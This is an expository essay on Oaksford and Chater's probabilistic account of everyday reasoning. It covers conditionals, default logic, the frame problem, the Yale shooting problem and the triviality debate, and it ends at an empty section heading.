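# Chater and Oaksford on World Knowledge, Plausible Models and Probability in Everyday Reasoning

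## Logical validity, uncertain inference and the question at issue

The psychology of reasoning studies how people draw conclusions from what they hear, read or already believe. Early experimenters marked those conclusions right or wrong by the rules of formal logic. Since the 1990s, a growing number of researchers have argued that probability theory is the better standard. The disagreement centers on ordinary inferences. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, because birds fly, but drops the conclusion on learning that Tweety is an ostrich.

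She has reasoned perfectly well, but the example, which the psychologists Oaksford and Chater (2001) use in *The probabilistic approach to human reasoning*, is awkward for logic. An argument starts from premises (here "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird") and ends with a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true. Validity depends on form alone. "All A are B; x is an A; so x is a B" is valid whatever A and B stand for, and whether or not the premises are true. "All birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies" is therefore valid, although its first premise is false.

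By definition, new information can never make a valid argument invalid. If a premise is added, the cases in which all the premises are true are a subset of the cases in which the original premises are true, and the conclusion holds in all of those. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. The inference about Tweety is not monotonic, because "Tweety is a bird" supports the conclusion and "Tweety is a bird and an ostrich" does not. Reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion is called nonmonotonic, or defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) finds it in medical diagnosis, science and daily life.

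A defender of logic could reply that "birds fly" was false all along and the reasoner should have rejected it. She cannot keep it as a strict rule, because if all birds fly and ostriches do not, Tweety the ostrich both flies and does not fly, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. But the same objection applies to most everyday rules. Oaksford and Chater (2009), in *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, give the example of the rule that if you put 50p in the Coke machine, you will get a Coke. This rule has exceptions, since the power may fail, the coin may stick, or the machine may be empty. If one possible exception makes a rule false, then nearly every rule that people live by is false, and it is hard to see how such rules could guide thought or action.

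Everyday inference means drawing conclusions from incomplete information. It relies on rules like these and, more generally, on world knowledge, which is everything a reasoner believes about how things work. The dispute over whether logic could scale up to all of this knowledge is older and began in artificial intelligence.

### Conditionals

The rule about the Coke machine is a conditional, a statement of the form "if p then q", where p is the antecedent and q is the consequent. Experimenters have studied four arguments that each combine a conditional with one other premise. For the conditional "If I turn the key, the car starts", the four arguments are as follows.

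| Inference | Further premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens (MP) | I turned the key (p) | The car started (q) | Yes |
| Modus tollens (MT) | The car did not start (not-q) | I did not turn the key (not-p) | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent (DA) | I did not turn the key (not-p) | The car did not start (not-q) | No |
| Affirming the consequent (AC) | The car started (q) | I turned the key (p) | No |

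DA and AC are invalid because the conditional allows for other ways the car could start, such as a thief hot-wiring it. Similarly, "if a bird is a swan, it is white" does not imply that a white bird is a swan.

People in experiments do not follow the last column. They accept MP more often than MT, and they accept DA and AC at rates well above zero. Conversation can even reverse MT. A later review, *New Paradigms in the Psychology of Reasoning* (Oaksford and Chater, 2020), observes that a listener who hears "the car did not start" will usually infer that the speaker *did* turn the key, because cars do not start on their own and the remark would not be worth making if nobody had tried to start the car.

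The textbook explanation of why MP and MT are valid relies on the material conditional, a version of "if p then q" whose truth depends only on whether p and q are true.

| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

MP is valid because q is true in the only row of the table where the conditional and p are both true. MT is valid because the last row is the only one where the conditional is true and q is false, and p is false there too. AC and DA are both invalid because in the third row the conditional and q are true but p is false.

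The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an argument for the bottom entries, which look arbitrary. Everyone agrees that the conditional is false in the second row, since otherwise MP could lead from truths to a falsehood. Suppose someone says "if it's a square, it has four sides" about a figure that nobody has seen. This is true whether the figure is a square, a rectangle or a triangle, and those three shapes correspond to the other three rows. So a conditional is sometimes true in each of those rows. If the truth or falsity of its parts settles whether a conditional is true, it must always be true in them.

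On the material reading of "if", any conditional with a false antecedent is true. From "the moon is not made of cheese" it follows validly that if the moon is made of cheese, then life exists on other planets. Almost nobody will accept this, and philosophers call such results the paradoxes of material implication. The material reading also lets us infer "if Tweety is a bird and an ostrich, Tweety flies" from "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies", even though ostriches can't fly. Logicians call this step strengthening the antecedent.

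The material conditional still has defenders, and some of their evidence is good. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and we know only that at least one is red. That seems enough to conclude that if x is not red, y is. The material conditional's truth table supports this inference, while many stronger readings of "if" do not. Gheorghiu (2026), in *In Defence of the Material Conditional*, attributes the apparent paradoxes to cognitive biases that confuse people about what the connective expresses. On his account, it expresses how things vary together, without implying that one depends on another.

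The objection to the material reading of conditionals that seems hardest to answer concerns uncertain beliefs. Suppose a voter thinks the Republicans will probably lose an election, and rejects the claim that if they win, they will double income tax. Her opinions are sensible, but on the material reading they are badly inconsistent. On that reading a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false, so if she thinks the antecedent is probably false, she ought to think the conditional is probably true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who reasoned with the material conditional could not tell believable conditionals from unbelievable ones whenever the antecedent was unlikely. Mathematicians rarely notice this defect because they treat their premises as certain, whereas other people mostly have to reason from premises they are unsure of.

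### Degrees of belief

On the subjective, or Bayesian, interpretation, a probability is a degree of belief, from 0 for a statement someone is sure is false to 1 for a statement she is sure is true. The conditional probability P(q|p) is the probability of q supposing that p is true, and it equals P(p and q) divided by P(p). In the Tweety example, Oaksford and Chater suggest that the probability of flying is 0.9 given only that something is a bird, near 0 given that it is a bird and an ostrich, and 0.96 given that it is a bird and a parrot. A person can hold all three beliefs without contradiction.

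If an aviary has 100 birds, of which 90 fly and four are flightless ostriches, the probability that a bird picked at random flies is 0.9. The probability is 0 if the bird is an ostrich and 90/96, or about 0.94, if it is not. The 0.9 was already an average over these two groups, so a reasoner who learns that Tweety is an ostrich changes her mind about Tweety and keeps her general belief about birds, which is what people do.

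Bayes' theorem turns a conditional probability around:

P(p|q) = P(q|p) × P(p) / P(q)

Suppose the keeper picks one of the 100 birds at random and mentions only that it does not fly. The probability that an ostrich does not fly is 1, the probability that a random bird is an ostrich is 0.04, and the probability that a random bird does not fly is 0.10. By Bayes' theorem, the keeper's remark raises the probability that the bird is an ostrich from 0.04 to 1 × 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. Counting gives the same answer, since four of the ten birds that do not fly are ostriches.

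This is a case of affirming the consequent: if it is an ostrich, it does not fly; it does not fly; so it is an ostrich. The argument is invalid, but the evidence still supports the conclusion, and how strongly depends on which birds are in the aviary. If 40 of the 100 birds were flightless, mostly penguins, the same remark would leave the probability at only 0.1. Oaksford and Chater stress that a conditional supplies P(q|p), which is all that MP needs, but that AC also requires some idea of how common p and q are, which the reasoner has to supply from world knowledge.

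### Two theories that begin from logic

Psychologists who took logic as their standard had to explain why people so often depart from it, and two theories came to dominate.

According to the theory of mental logic, associated above all with Martin Braine and Lance Rips in the United States, the mind contains formal rules of inference and applies them to sentence-like representations. A person who learns that the car starts if she turns the key, and that she has turned it, matches the two statements to the pattern "if p then q; p" and derives q, whatever the subject matter. Errors occur when a proof is long, because each step takes up working memory, or when the mind lacks a rule it needs. These theorists usually assume a rule for MP and none for MT. To reach the MT conclusion, a reasoner who knows that the car did not start might suppose that she turned the key, derive by MP that the car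 started, notice the contradiction, and reject the supposition. This takes several steps where MP takes one, which would explain why people manage MT less often.

Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models does not use formal rules. A mental model represents a possibility in which the premises are true. People reason by building a model, reading off a conclusion that holds in it, and then searching for a counterexample, which is another model of the premises in which the conclusion is false. Take the premises "some bakers are athletes" and "no bakers are chemists". The first model people build may keep athletes and chemists entirely apart, and people often conclude that no athletes are chemists. A second model, in which some athletes who are not bakers are chemists, refutes this. It may suggest instead that some chemists are not athletes, but a third model, in which every chemist is an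 athlete, rules that out too. In all three models, some athletes are not chemists. As Chater and Oaksford (2001) explain in *Human rationality and the psychology of reasoning*, the theory correctly predicts that a problem with three models is harder than a problem with one. Mental logic does not predict the difference, because the formal proofs are about equally long. The mental models theory also has its own account of MT, in which people start with a model where p and q are both true and must flesh out the remaining possibilities before they can see what follows from not-q.

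Both theories, in their original form, imply that people are rational in principle but make mistakes in practice. Johnson-Laird has since moved further from conventional logic. In *Logic, probability, and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin (2015) count monotonicity and the paradoxes among the reasons why logic alone cannot describe human deduction, and argue that mental models avoid both problems. In one of their examples, people learn that if someone pulled the trigger, the gun fired; that someone pulled the trigger; and that the gun did not fire. Most try to explain what happened, for instance by suggesting that someone had emptied the chamber.

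### What the mind computes, and how

Cognitive scientists distinguish levels of explanation, following the vision researcher David Marr. A theory at the computational level specifies what problem a mind solves and what counts as a right answer. A theory at the algorithmic level specifies the steps by which the mind finds that answer. For a cash register, addition is the computational level, and whether the machine adds in decimal or binary is a question about the algorithm. Johnson-Laird (1999), in *Deductive Reasoning*, makes much the same distinction between accounts of what people compute when they make deductions and accounts of how they compute it. Mental logic and the original theory of mental models were rival algorithms for the same computational task, valid inference.

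Probabilistic theories of reasoning mostly redefine the task people are performing and leave open the mental steps they take. They therefore do not imply that people calculate probabilities in their heads, and poor performance on textbook probability puzzles does not refute them. Oaksford and Chater draw a comparison with the retina, which may compute complex transformations of an image even in people who could not solve the corresponding mathematics problem. For the same reason, what people say about their reasoning is only indirect evidence about these theories. In *Reasoning beyond clicks*, participants who explained their answers to conditional problems mentioned counterexamples more often than likelihoods. This result favours mental models as an account of the steps. It is weaker evidence against a theory of what counts as a good answer, though proponents of probability still need to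 explain why participants so rarely talk about likelihoods.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater claim that everyday reasoning is uncertain inference based on world knowledge, and that at the computational level probability theory describes it better than logic does. In their 2001 review, they conceded that every theory of reasoning, including their own, still had to explain how world knowledge yields only the most plausible model of some premises, only the most relevant information, or the probabilities of events.

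## Logic-based commonsense and its critics, 1959 to 1993

The attempt to express common sense in logic began in 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy described a program he called the advice taker. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed that the program hold its beliefs as sentences in a formal language and decide what to do by deducing consequences from them. By his definition, a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what people tell it.

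His example was a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with particular facts, such as that the man's car is at his home and that his home and the airport are in the same county, and with general rules, such as that a person with a car can drive between any two places in a county. It deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport. The plan was appealing because anyone could improve the program by telling it more, without knowing how it worked.

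The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel harshly criticized the paper in the discussion of it. He thought the decisive question was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few to use as premises. McCarthy left that question for later work. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) returned to the plan in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They divided intelligence into a representation of the world from which solutions follow and a mechanism that finds the solutions, and they wrote only about the representation.

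### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes described the world as a series of situations, each a complete state of affairs at one moment. A fluent is anything that can differ between situations, such as where John is, and an action leads from one situation to the next. In one example, a caller with a telephone and a phone book looks up the number of a friend who is at home, then dials it. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that the two would end up in conversation, which should have been easy. The conclusion did not follow, because no premise implied that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend was still at home.

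They could add a premise to cover this, but every other action would need such premises too. With n actions and m fluents, they might have to write as many as mn conditions, so 100 actions and 1,000 fluents would need up to 100,000. They would use nearly all of these to state that something does not happen, for example, that looking up a number does not move the friend. The frame problem, in its original technical form, is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

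The telephone example also has exceptions. The page with the friend's number may be missing, somebody may have inked the number out, or the telephone system may be down. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven possibilities and said they could think of as many more as they wished, so nobody could write them all into the rule. They suggested an operator, "normally". If something normally holds and is consistent with the other sentences in the program's store, the program may conclude that it probably holds. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

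### Default logic

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist in Canada, made a precise logic out of much the same idea. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default has a precondition α, an assumption β and a conclusion γ:

α : M β / γ

A reasoner who believes α, and for whom β is consistent with everything she believes, may believe γ. The default for birds is

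bird(x) : M flies(x) / flies(x)

If a reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird, nothing she believes contradicts his flying, so the default rule that birds fly applies and she concludes that he flies. If she also believes that Tweety is an ostrich and that no ostrich flies, his flying would contradict her beliefs, so the default does not apply and she concludes that he does not fly. So far default logic matches how people reason, and she never has to give up the rule about birds.

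The trouble starts when two defaults clash. Most everyday rules have exceptions, so suppose that "ostriches do not fly" is a default as well:

ostrich(x) : M not-flies(x) / not-flies(x)

Tweety is a bird and an ostrich. A reasoner who applies the bird default first concludes that he flies, which blocks the ostrich default. A reasoner who applies the ostrich default first concludes that he does not fly, which blocks the bird default. Reiter called the possible end points of this process extensions. An extension contains the original facts, everything that follows from its members by ordinary deduction, and the conclusion of every default whose precondition it contains and whose assumption it does not contradict. It contains nothing without such support. The theory about Tweety has two extensions, one in which he flies and one in which he does not.

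Reiter held that a reasoner selects one extension and reasons inside it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, objected that default logic gives no way to select one. They therefore counted as conclusions only statements true in every extension. By that standard, if Tweety flies in one extension and not in another, the reasoner can conclude only that he flies or does not fly, which the reasoner already knew.

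Sometimes a reasoner ought to stop there. In Hanks and McDermott's example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically not, and Nixon is both. They found it hard to imagine what else a logic could license in that case. But nobody hesitates over the ostrich, although the two examples have the same form. Poole (1985) proposed to separate them by preferring the more specific default. All emus are birds but not all birds are emus, so a default about emus should override one about birds. This rule handles flightless birds well, but it doesn't resolve the Nixon case, and it did not help with the next example either.

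### The Yale shooting problem

Many people assumed that nonmonotonic logics could solve the frame problem. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tested this with a very short story in which a person is alive and someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots him. The question is whether he is dead.

They wrote the story in a formalism that McCarthy had proposed. Its one general rule is that facts persist through events unless they are abnormal with respect to the event. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him, and makes his being alive abnormal with respect to the shooting. McCarthy's technique of circumscription then minimizes abnormalities by considering only minimal models, the interpretations that satisfy the premises and whose set of abnormalities cannot be reduced any further. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the minimal models.

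The intended model has one abnormality, the victim's ceasing to be alive when shot. Hanks and McDermott found another model with only one.

| Model | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead |
| Unintended | Alive | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive |

In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. That is abnormal, but the victim then survives the shot, which avoids the abnormality of his death. Each model has one abnormality that the other lacks, so both are minimal, and it follows only that the victim is alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Reiter's default logic and with the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent.

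People get the story right because they follow it forwards in time. The unintended model comes from working backwards, by assuming that the victim survives the shot and inferring that the gun was not loaded, so something must have happened during the wait. Yoav Shoham proposed a logic in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to give priority to earlier moments. Hanks and McDermott granted that both proposals handled examples of this kind, but they were unimpressed. They argued that if a logician has to find a special ordering for each kind of problem, and can justify it only by the answers people give, then the ordering is the theory of reasoning and the logic is only a notation for it. They added that even the preference for late abnormalities depends on the case. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable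 to assume that the gun was no longer loaded, a judgement that draws on knowledge about guns and their owners.

McCarthy (1986) commented on an earlier report of the work in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He favoured putting any definite knowledge, for instance that night lasts until dawn, into the description of the default itself. This is sensible, but it assumes that somebody already knows which knowledge belongs with which default.

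### McDermott changes his mind

In 1987 McDermott published *A Critique of Pure Reason*, in which he gave up the programme he had worked on for years. His main target was a proposal by Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author of 1969, to write down the everyday physics of liquids, containers and movement in logic. McDermott blamed the slow progress on the premise behind the whole project, that a large part of reasoning is deduction or close to it, which he had come to believe was false. Nonmonotonic rules had not rescued the premise, as the shooting problem showed.

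*Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with replies from other researchers. Jon Doyle, who had developed nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely agreed with him. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) objected mainly to McDermott's regret at what he was leaving behind. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) compared McDermott to a child who has discovered that there is no Santa Claus and does not want to believe it, and thought he had not gone far enough. McCarthy did not give up on logic, but he too had doubts about Hayes's proposal. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, McCarthy (1986) called the proposal the wrong track and admitted that it was not obvious how to set up a general framework for everyday physics. McCarthy (1987) also acknowledged that the difficulties of expressing common sense in logic seemed to require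 extensions of logic that were only beginning to develop.

### The cost of checking consistency

Even where default logic gives the right answer, reaching it can take far too long. A default applies only if its assumption is consistent with everything the reasoner believes. In propositional logic, where the basic units are whole statements, a set of beliefs is consistent if some assignment of true or false to the basic statements makes every belief true. With 100 basic statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Better methods exist, but every known method takes exponentially long on some inputs. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

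Default logic adds a further difficulty, because the reasoner must also find out which defaults can be applied together. If her beliefs include 20 separate clashes like the one about Nixon, there are 2²⁰ extensions, more than a million. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether a conclusion belongs to at least one extension of a propositional default theory is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and that deciding whether it belongs to every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Both classes lie one level above NP. As far as anyone knows, both problems would remain hard even for a machine that could check consistency in a single step. If the beliefs also contain words like "all" and "some", no procedure works in general, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether any given set of such sentences is consistent.

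### Against logicist cognitive science

Oaksford and Chater brought these problems into psychology in their 1991 paper *Against Logicist Cognitive Science*. Logicism is the view that thought consists of logical inference over sentence-like representations, and its best-known defenders were the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Oaksford and Chater (2014) restate the main argument in *Probabilistic Single Function Dual Process Theory and Logic Programming*.

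1. According to logicism, world knowledge is a consistent store of logical sentences, and people reason by applying rules of inference to that store together with whatever they have just learned.
2. Everyday inference is defeasible, since almost every generalization outside mathematics has exceptions.
3. Classical logic cannot accommodate this, because exceptions such as the ostrich lead it into contradiction.
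4. Nonmonotonic logics avoid the contradiction but miss the conclusions that people draw. When defaults clash, what remains is that Tweety flies or does not fly.
5. Nonmonotonic logics also do not scale up. Each default requires a consistency check against the whole store, and the cost of the check explodes as the store grows.
6. Logic therefore explains neither what people compute in everyday inference nor how they compute it.

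Step 5 is persuasive because people show the opposite pattern. Ford (2005) quotes a 1998 passage in which Oaksford and Chater say that people do badly at deduction and manage only tiny problems, yet draw plausible conclusions from vast amounts of knowledge with no apparent effort. If everyday inference were deduction with a larger set of premises, it should be harder than those tiny problems.

Oaksford and Chater also relied on Fodor, who defended logicism but had supplied some of the best material against it. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor described two properties of belief fixation, the way people settle what to believe, and he took both from the way scientists confirm theories. Belief fixation is isotropic, meaning that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, so a fact about botany could bear on a question in astronomy. It is also Quinean, after the philosopher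 W. V. Quine, meaning that a belief's plausibility depends on the whole system of beliefs, for instance on how simple the system would be with that belief added.

Because of isotropy, nobody can shorten the consistency check by deciding in advance which beliefs matter. The Quinean property raises a problem that would remain even if the check took no computation, because a conclusion can be consistent with everything someone believes and still be implausible. Suppose someone saw an "out of order" sign on a Coke machine yesterday. That is consistent with the machine working today, so the default that coins produce Cokes still applies, and she loses her 50p. Adding a default about signs would give her two conflicting defaults. *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind* (1997), which Chater co-wrote, calls these difficulties the problems of right information and right reason. The first is that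 the knowledge needed for an everyday inference has no bounds, and the second is that nobody has workable principles for nonmonotonic inference.

### Garnham's defence of mental models

The 1991 argument targeted formal rules, which Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models does not use. Alan Garnham, a psychologist sympathetic to that theory, defended it in 1993 in *Is logicist cognitive science possible?* On the mental-models view, people can revise their models when they learn something new. Nonmonotonic reasoning then seems to need no special logic, because a revised model yields different conclusions.

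Chater and Oaksford replied in the same issue of *Mind and Language* with *Logicism, Mental Models and Everyday Reasoning* (1993), arguing that the search for counterexamples has the same problem. In a laboratory problem about bakers and athletes, the reasoner searches a handful of models of two premises. In everyday inference, the models must also fit her world knowledge, and finding out whether a model fits everything she believes is the consistency check again. An exhaustive search would also nearly always find a possible situation in which the premises are true and an everyday conclusion is false (Tweety has a broken wing, or is very young), so she would conclude almost nothing. If she stops at the first model that comes to mind, the theory has to explain why that one came to mind, which at the time it did not.

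I think of this exchange as the one in which the later problem of the most plausible model first appears clearly.

Oaksford and Chater soon broadened their criticism. In *Theories of reasoning and the computational explanation of everyday inference* (1995), they argued that the reasoning theories of the time would not scale up to everyday inference, and that logic misdescribed what people do even in many laboratory tasks.

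The psychologist Jonathan Evans, whom Oaksford and Chater had criticised on similar grounds in 1992, partly conceded the point. In *Reasoning with Bounded Rationality* he accepted that nobody can reason about complex problems by explicit deduction, whether with rules or with models, but held that people do reason explicitly about simple, important ones. This suggests that a fast, associative system handles world knowledge and a slow, deliberate system handles logic. Oaksford and Chater reply that the two systems have to share beliefs. Suppose the slow system rejects "birds fly" as false because ostriches don't. If the fast system keeps the rule, the two systems contradict each other. If it drops this rule and every other rule with exceptions, almost no general knowledge is left. The reply works against a slow system that uses classical logic, but less well against one that uses default logic,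 which can allow for ostriches without rejecting the rule.

### Hard problems and approximate minds

Step 5 is weaker than it looks. A worst-case result concerns the hardest inputs of a given size, and a person's beliefs may be nothing like those. Programs that check propositional consistency routinely handle engineering problems with very many statements, because they can exploit the structure of those problems. The check also doesn't have to be exact. A person could test a default against the few beliefs that come to mind and accept an occasional mistake, as people plainly do.

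Probabilistic accounts face the same difficulty. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, the standard way of making probability manageable, is also NP-hard. Oaksford and Chater avoid the problem by treating probability as a computational-level theory, which leaves open how the mind arrives at its answers, but a logician can defend default logic in the same way.

However, approximation does not remove the difficulty Fodor described. Checking only a few beliefs works if they are the relevant ones, but the theory still has to explain how a person finds them. Approximation also does not help with step 4, because a good approximation to "Tweety flies or does not fly" is no more useful than the exact answer. Whether logic fails as an account of everyday inference therefore depends mostly on whether logicians can derive the right conclusions from it.

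### What solving the technical frame problem changed

On the shooting problem, they did. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, showed how to state concisely what does not change, in ordinary monotonic logic, for worlds in which the actions are fully specified. Reiter developed the idea in 1991 into what he called successor-state axioms. Each fluent F gets a single axiom:

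F is true after an action if and only if the action makes F true, or F was true before and the action does not make it false.

Under the axiom for the gun, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action neither fired nor unloaded it. Waiting does neither, so the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. The unintended model violates the axiom. In the small world of 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, 1,000 such axioms replace up to 100,000 separate conditions. Murray Shanahan reached a similar result with circumscription in his book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997). He minimized the events and their effects first, then applied the rule that facts persist, which ruled out models where the victim survives because the gun is unloaded without cause.

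This invalidates the most famous example supporting step 4, and Oaksford and Chater accept that methods of this kind have solved the technical frame problem. In 2014 they also granted that labelling each rule's exceptions explicitly, as logic programming does, keeps searches through fairly large databases manageable, but they doubted that the mind stores knowledge that way.

But the axiom for the gun is correct only if whoever wrote it listed everything that can unload a gun. The list is short in the story, but in real life a worried friend may have removed the bullets, and a reasoner may have to infer this from a remark the friend made at breakfast. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* therefore separates the technical problem from a philosophical one, Fodor's problem of how a mind finds what is relevant when anything might be. Successor-state axioms assume that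 someone has already worked out what is relevant.

The handbook chapter *Reasoning* reports that psychologists almost unanimously consider orthodox logic an inadequate basis for rational inference, and cites the 1991 paper in support. The case for probability needed separate arguments. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had considered attaching probabilities to every sentence, but objected that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers.

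In *The New Tweety Puzzle*, Unterhuber and Schurz (2013) use the example of Tweety to challenge probabilistic theories of belief. Someone who is certain that Tweety is a penguin is also certain that he is a bird, so supposing that he is a bird adds no information. For her, the probability that Tweety flies given that he is a bird therefore equals the probability that he flies given that he is a penguin, which is about 0. Yet she still believes that birds generally fly. To hold both beliefs, she has to distinguish the proportion of birds that fly from her degree of belief that this particular bird flies, and a theory of everyday inference has to explain how she gets from one to the other.

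## Probability as a logic of uncertain belief, 1965 to 1993

While computer scientists were extending logic to cover exceptions, a few philosophers were asking how confident a person should be in a statement of the form "if p, then q." Their answer gave psychologists most of the tools for a probabilistic theory of reasoning.

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1929 he wrote that two people who argue about "if p, will q?", and who are both in doubt about p, are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Philosophers call this procedure the Ramsey test. Someone who wonders whether the road will be impassable if it snows supposes that it snows, keeps her other beliefs as far as she can, and asks how likely the road is to be blocked. Ramsey thought that in doing so she fixes her degree of belief in q given p, which suggests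 a formula:

P(if p then q) = P(q|p), provided that P(p) is above 0

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington later named this the Equation, and psychologists have since tested whether people's judgments follow it. In *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, Edgington (1986) asks how likely it is that a fair die will land six if it lands on an even number. Six is one of three even numbers, so the answer is 1/3. On the material reading the answer is 2/3, because the conditional is true if the die lands on 1, 3, 5 or 6.

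The material reading also makes confidence in a conditional change when it should not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of snow is 0.5, and the chance that the road will be impassable if it snows is 0.2. The material conditional is true if there is no snow, or if there is snow and the road is impassable, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. When a new forecast cuts the chance of snow to 0.25, this probability rises to 0.8, although the forecast gives no new information about the road. Under the Equation, the conditional's probability stays at 0.2.

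The Equation also accounts for the best evidence in favour of the material conditional, the bag that holds at least one red ball. If a person is certain that at least one ball is red but unsure about ball x, then y is red in every case where x is not, so the conditional probability is 1. Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, shows when this kind of inference goes wrong. An example is the seemingly valid inference from "either Dr. A or Dr. B will attend the patient" to "if Dr. A does not attend, Dr. B will". Suppose a nurse is 0.95 certain that one of them will come. If she is 0.5 certain of Dr. A, the probability that Dr. A does not come is 0.5, and the probability that Dr. B comes without Dr. A is 0.45, so the conditional has a probability of 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. But if she is 0.94 certain of Dr. A, and believes the "either/or" for that reason, those probabilities are 0.06 and 0.01,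 and the conditional drops to about 0.17.

### Lewis's triviality result

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, treated the conditional "if p then q" as a statement whose probability equals P(q|p). In 1976 David Lewis proved that no statement has that probability in every state of belief.

Suppose that "if it lands even, it lands six" is an ordinary statement, either true or false however the die lands, and that the Equation holds whatever a person believes. Suppose also that when they learn a fact, their new probability for any statement is their old probability for it given that fact.

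1. If she learns that the die landed six, she becomes certain of six given even. By the Equation, the conditional now has a probability of 1.
2. If she learns that it did not land six, the probability of six given even is 0, and so is that of the conditional.
3. Before she learns anything, her probability for a statement must be the average of its values in these two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. That gives 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6.
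4. But the Equation gives 1/3.

The same steps work for other choices of p and q, and they always give P(q|p) = P(q), which would mean that p never has a bearing on q. Lewis called this a triviality result because the Equation holds only for beliefs so simple that they never spread probability over three incompatible possibilities.

Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, extended his proof to answer two objections. He proved the result for evidence that is as specific as the person can make it, because a critic might say that "it did not land six" is too vague to be everything a person learns. He also proved it for evidence that raises a probability only part of the way to certainty, because a critic might say that evidence never makes anyone completely certain. A critic can still avoid the result by letting the meaning of "if" vary with the beliefs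 of the person using it.

The main reply, from Adams and Edgington, is to keep the Equation and deny that a conditional has a truth value of its own. To believe "if p, then q" is to believe q on the supposition that p. Adams compares it to a bet. A bet that the die lands six if it lands even wins on a six, loses on a two or a four, and is called off if the number is odd. Confidence in the conditional is the chance of winning given that the bet stands, which is 1/3. Step 3 of the proof then fails because it treats the conditional as true or false in every outcome.

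Lewis preferred another reply, which he gave in a 1986 postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, the paper containing his original proof. He held that "if p then q" is true whenever the material conditional is true, and that P(q|p) governs only whether people are willing to assert it. He took the details from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who thought that "if" signals that the speaker's belief in the conditional does not depend on p being false.

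Edgington tested an earlier defence of this kind with an imaginary opinion poll. An honest man who thinks that Labour will lose an election answers yes, no or no opinion to a list of sentences. He should say yes to any sentence of the form "Either Labour will lose or X", however odd it would be to volunteer it. But he says no to "If Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service". The pollster is asking only what he believes, so rules about what is worth asserting cannot explain the difference. I think this is decisive against the earlier defence and awkward for Lewis's, which has to say that the man is mistaken about what he believes.

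Adams and Edgington's reply creates a problem when people join conditionals together. A mother tells her children that if it doesn't rain they will go to the beach, and if it rains they will go to the cinema. One of the antecedents must be false. If a conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false, and a joint statement is true only when both halves are, then the mother's promise can never be true. One repair is to count it as true when one half is true and the other has no truth value. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, objected in 2026 that on this rule, joining a conditional to any logical truth turns it into a material conditional. Others have developed more complex theories that handle such cases, but none is generally accepted. Psychologists have mostly studied simple conditionals, which this dispute doesn't affect.

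For a long time, psychologists of reasoning ignored the philosophical discussion of conditionals. Oaksford and Chater pointed out in *Conditional Probability and the Cognitive Science of Conditional Reasoning* (2003) that theories of mental logic and mental models still took the material conditional as their standard, although most philosophers who studied "if" had given it up.

### Validity for uncertain premises

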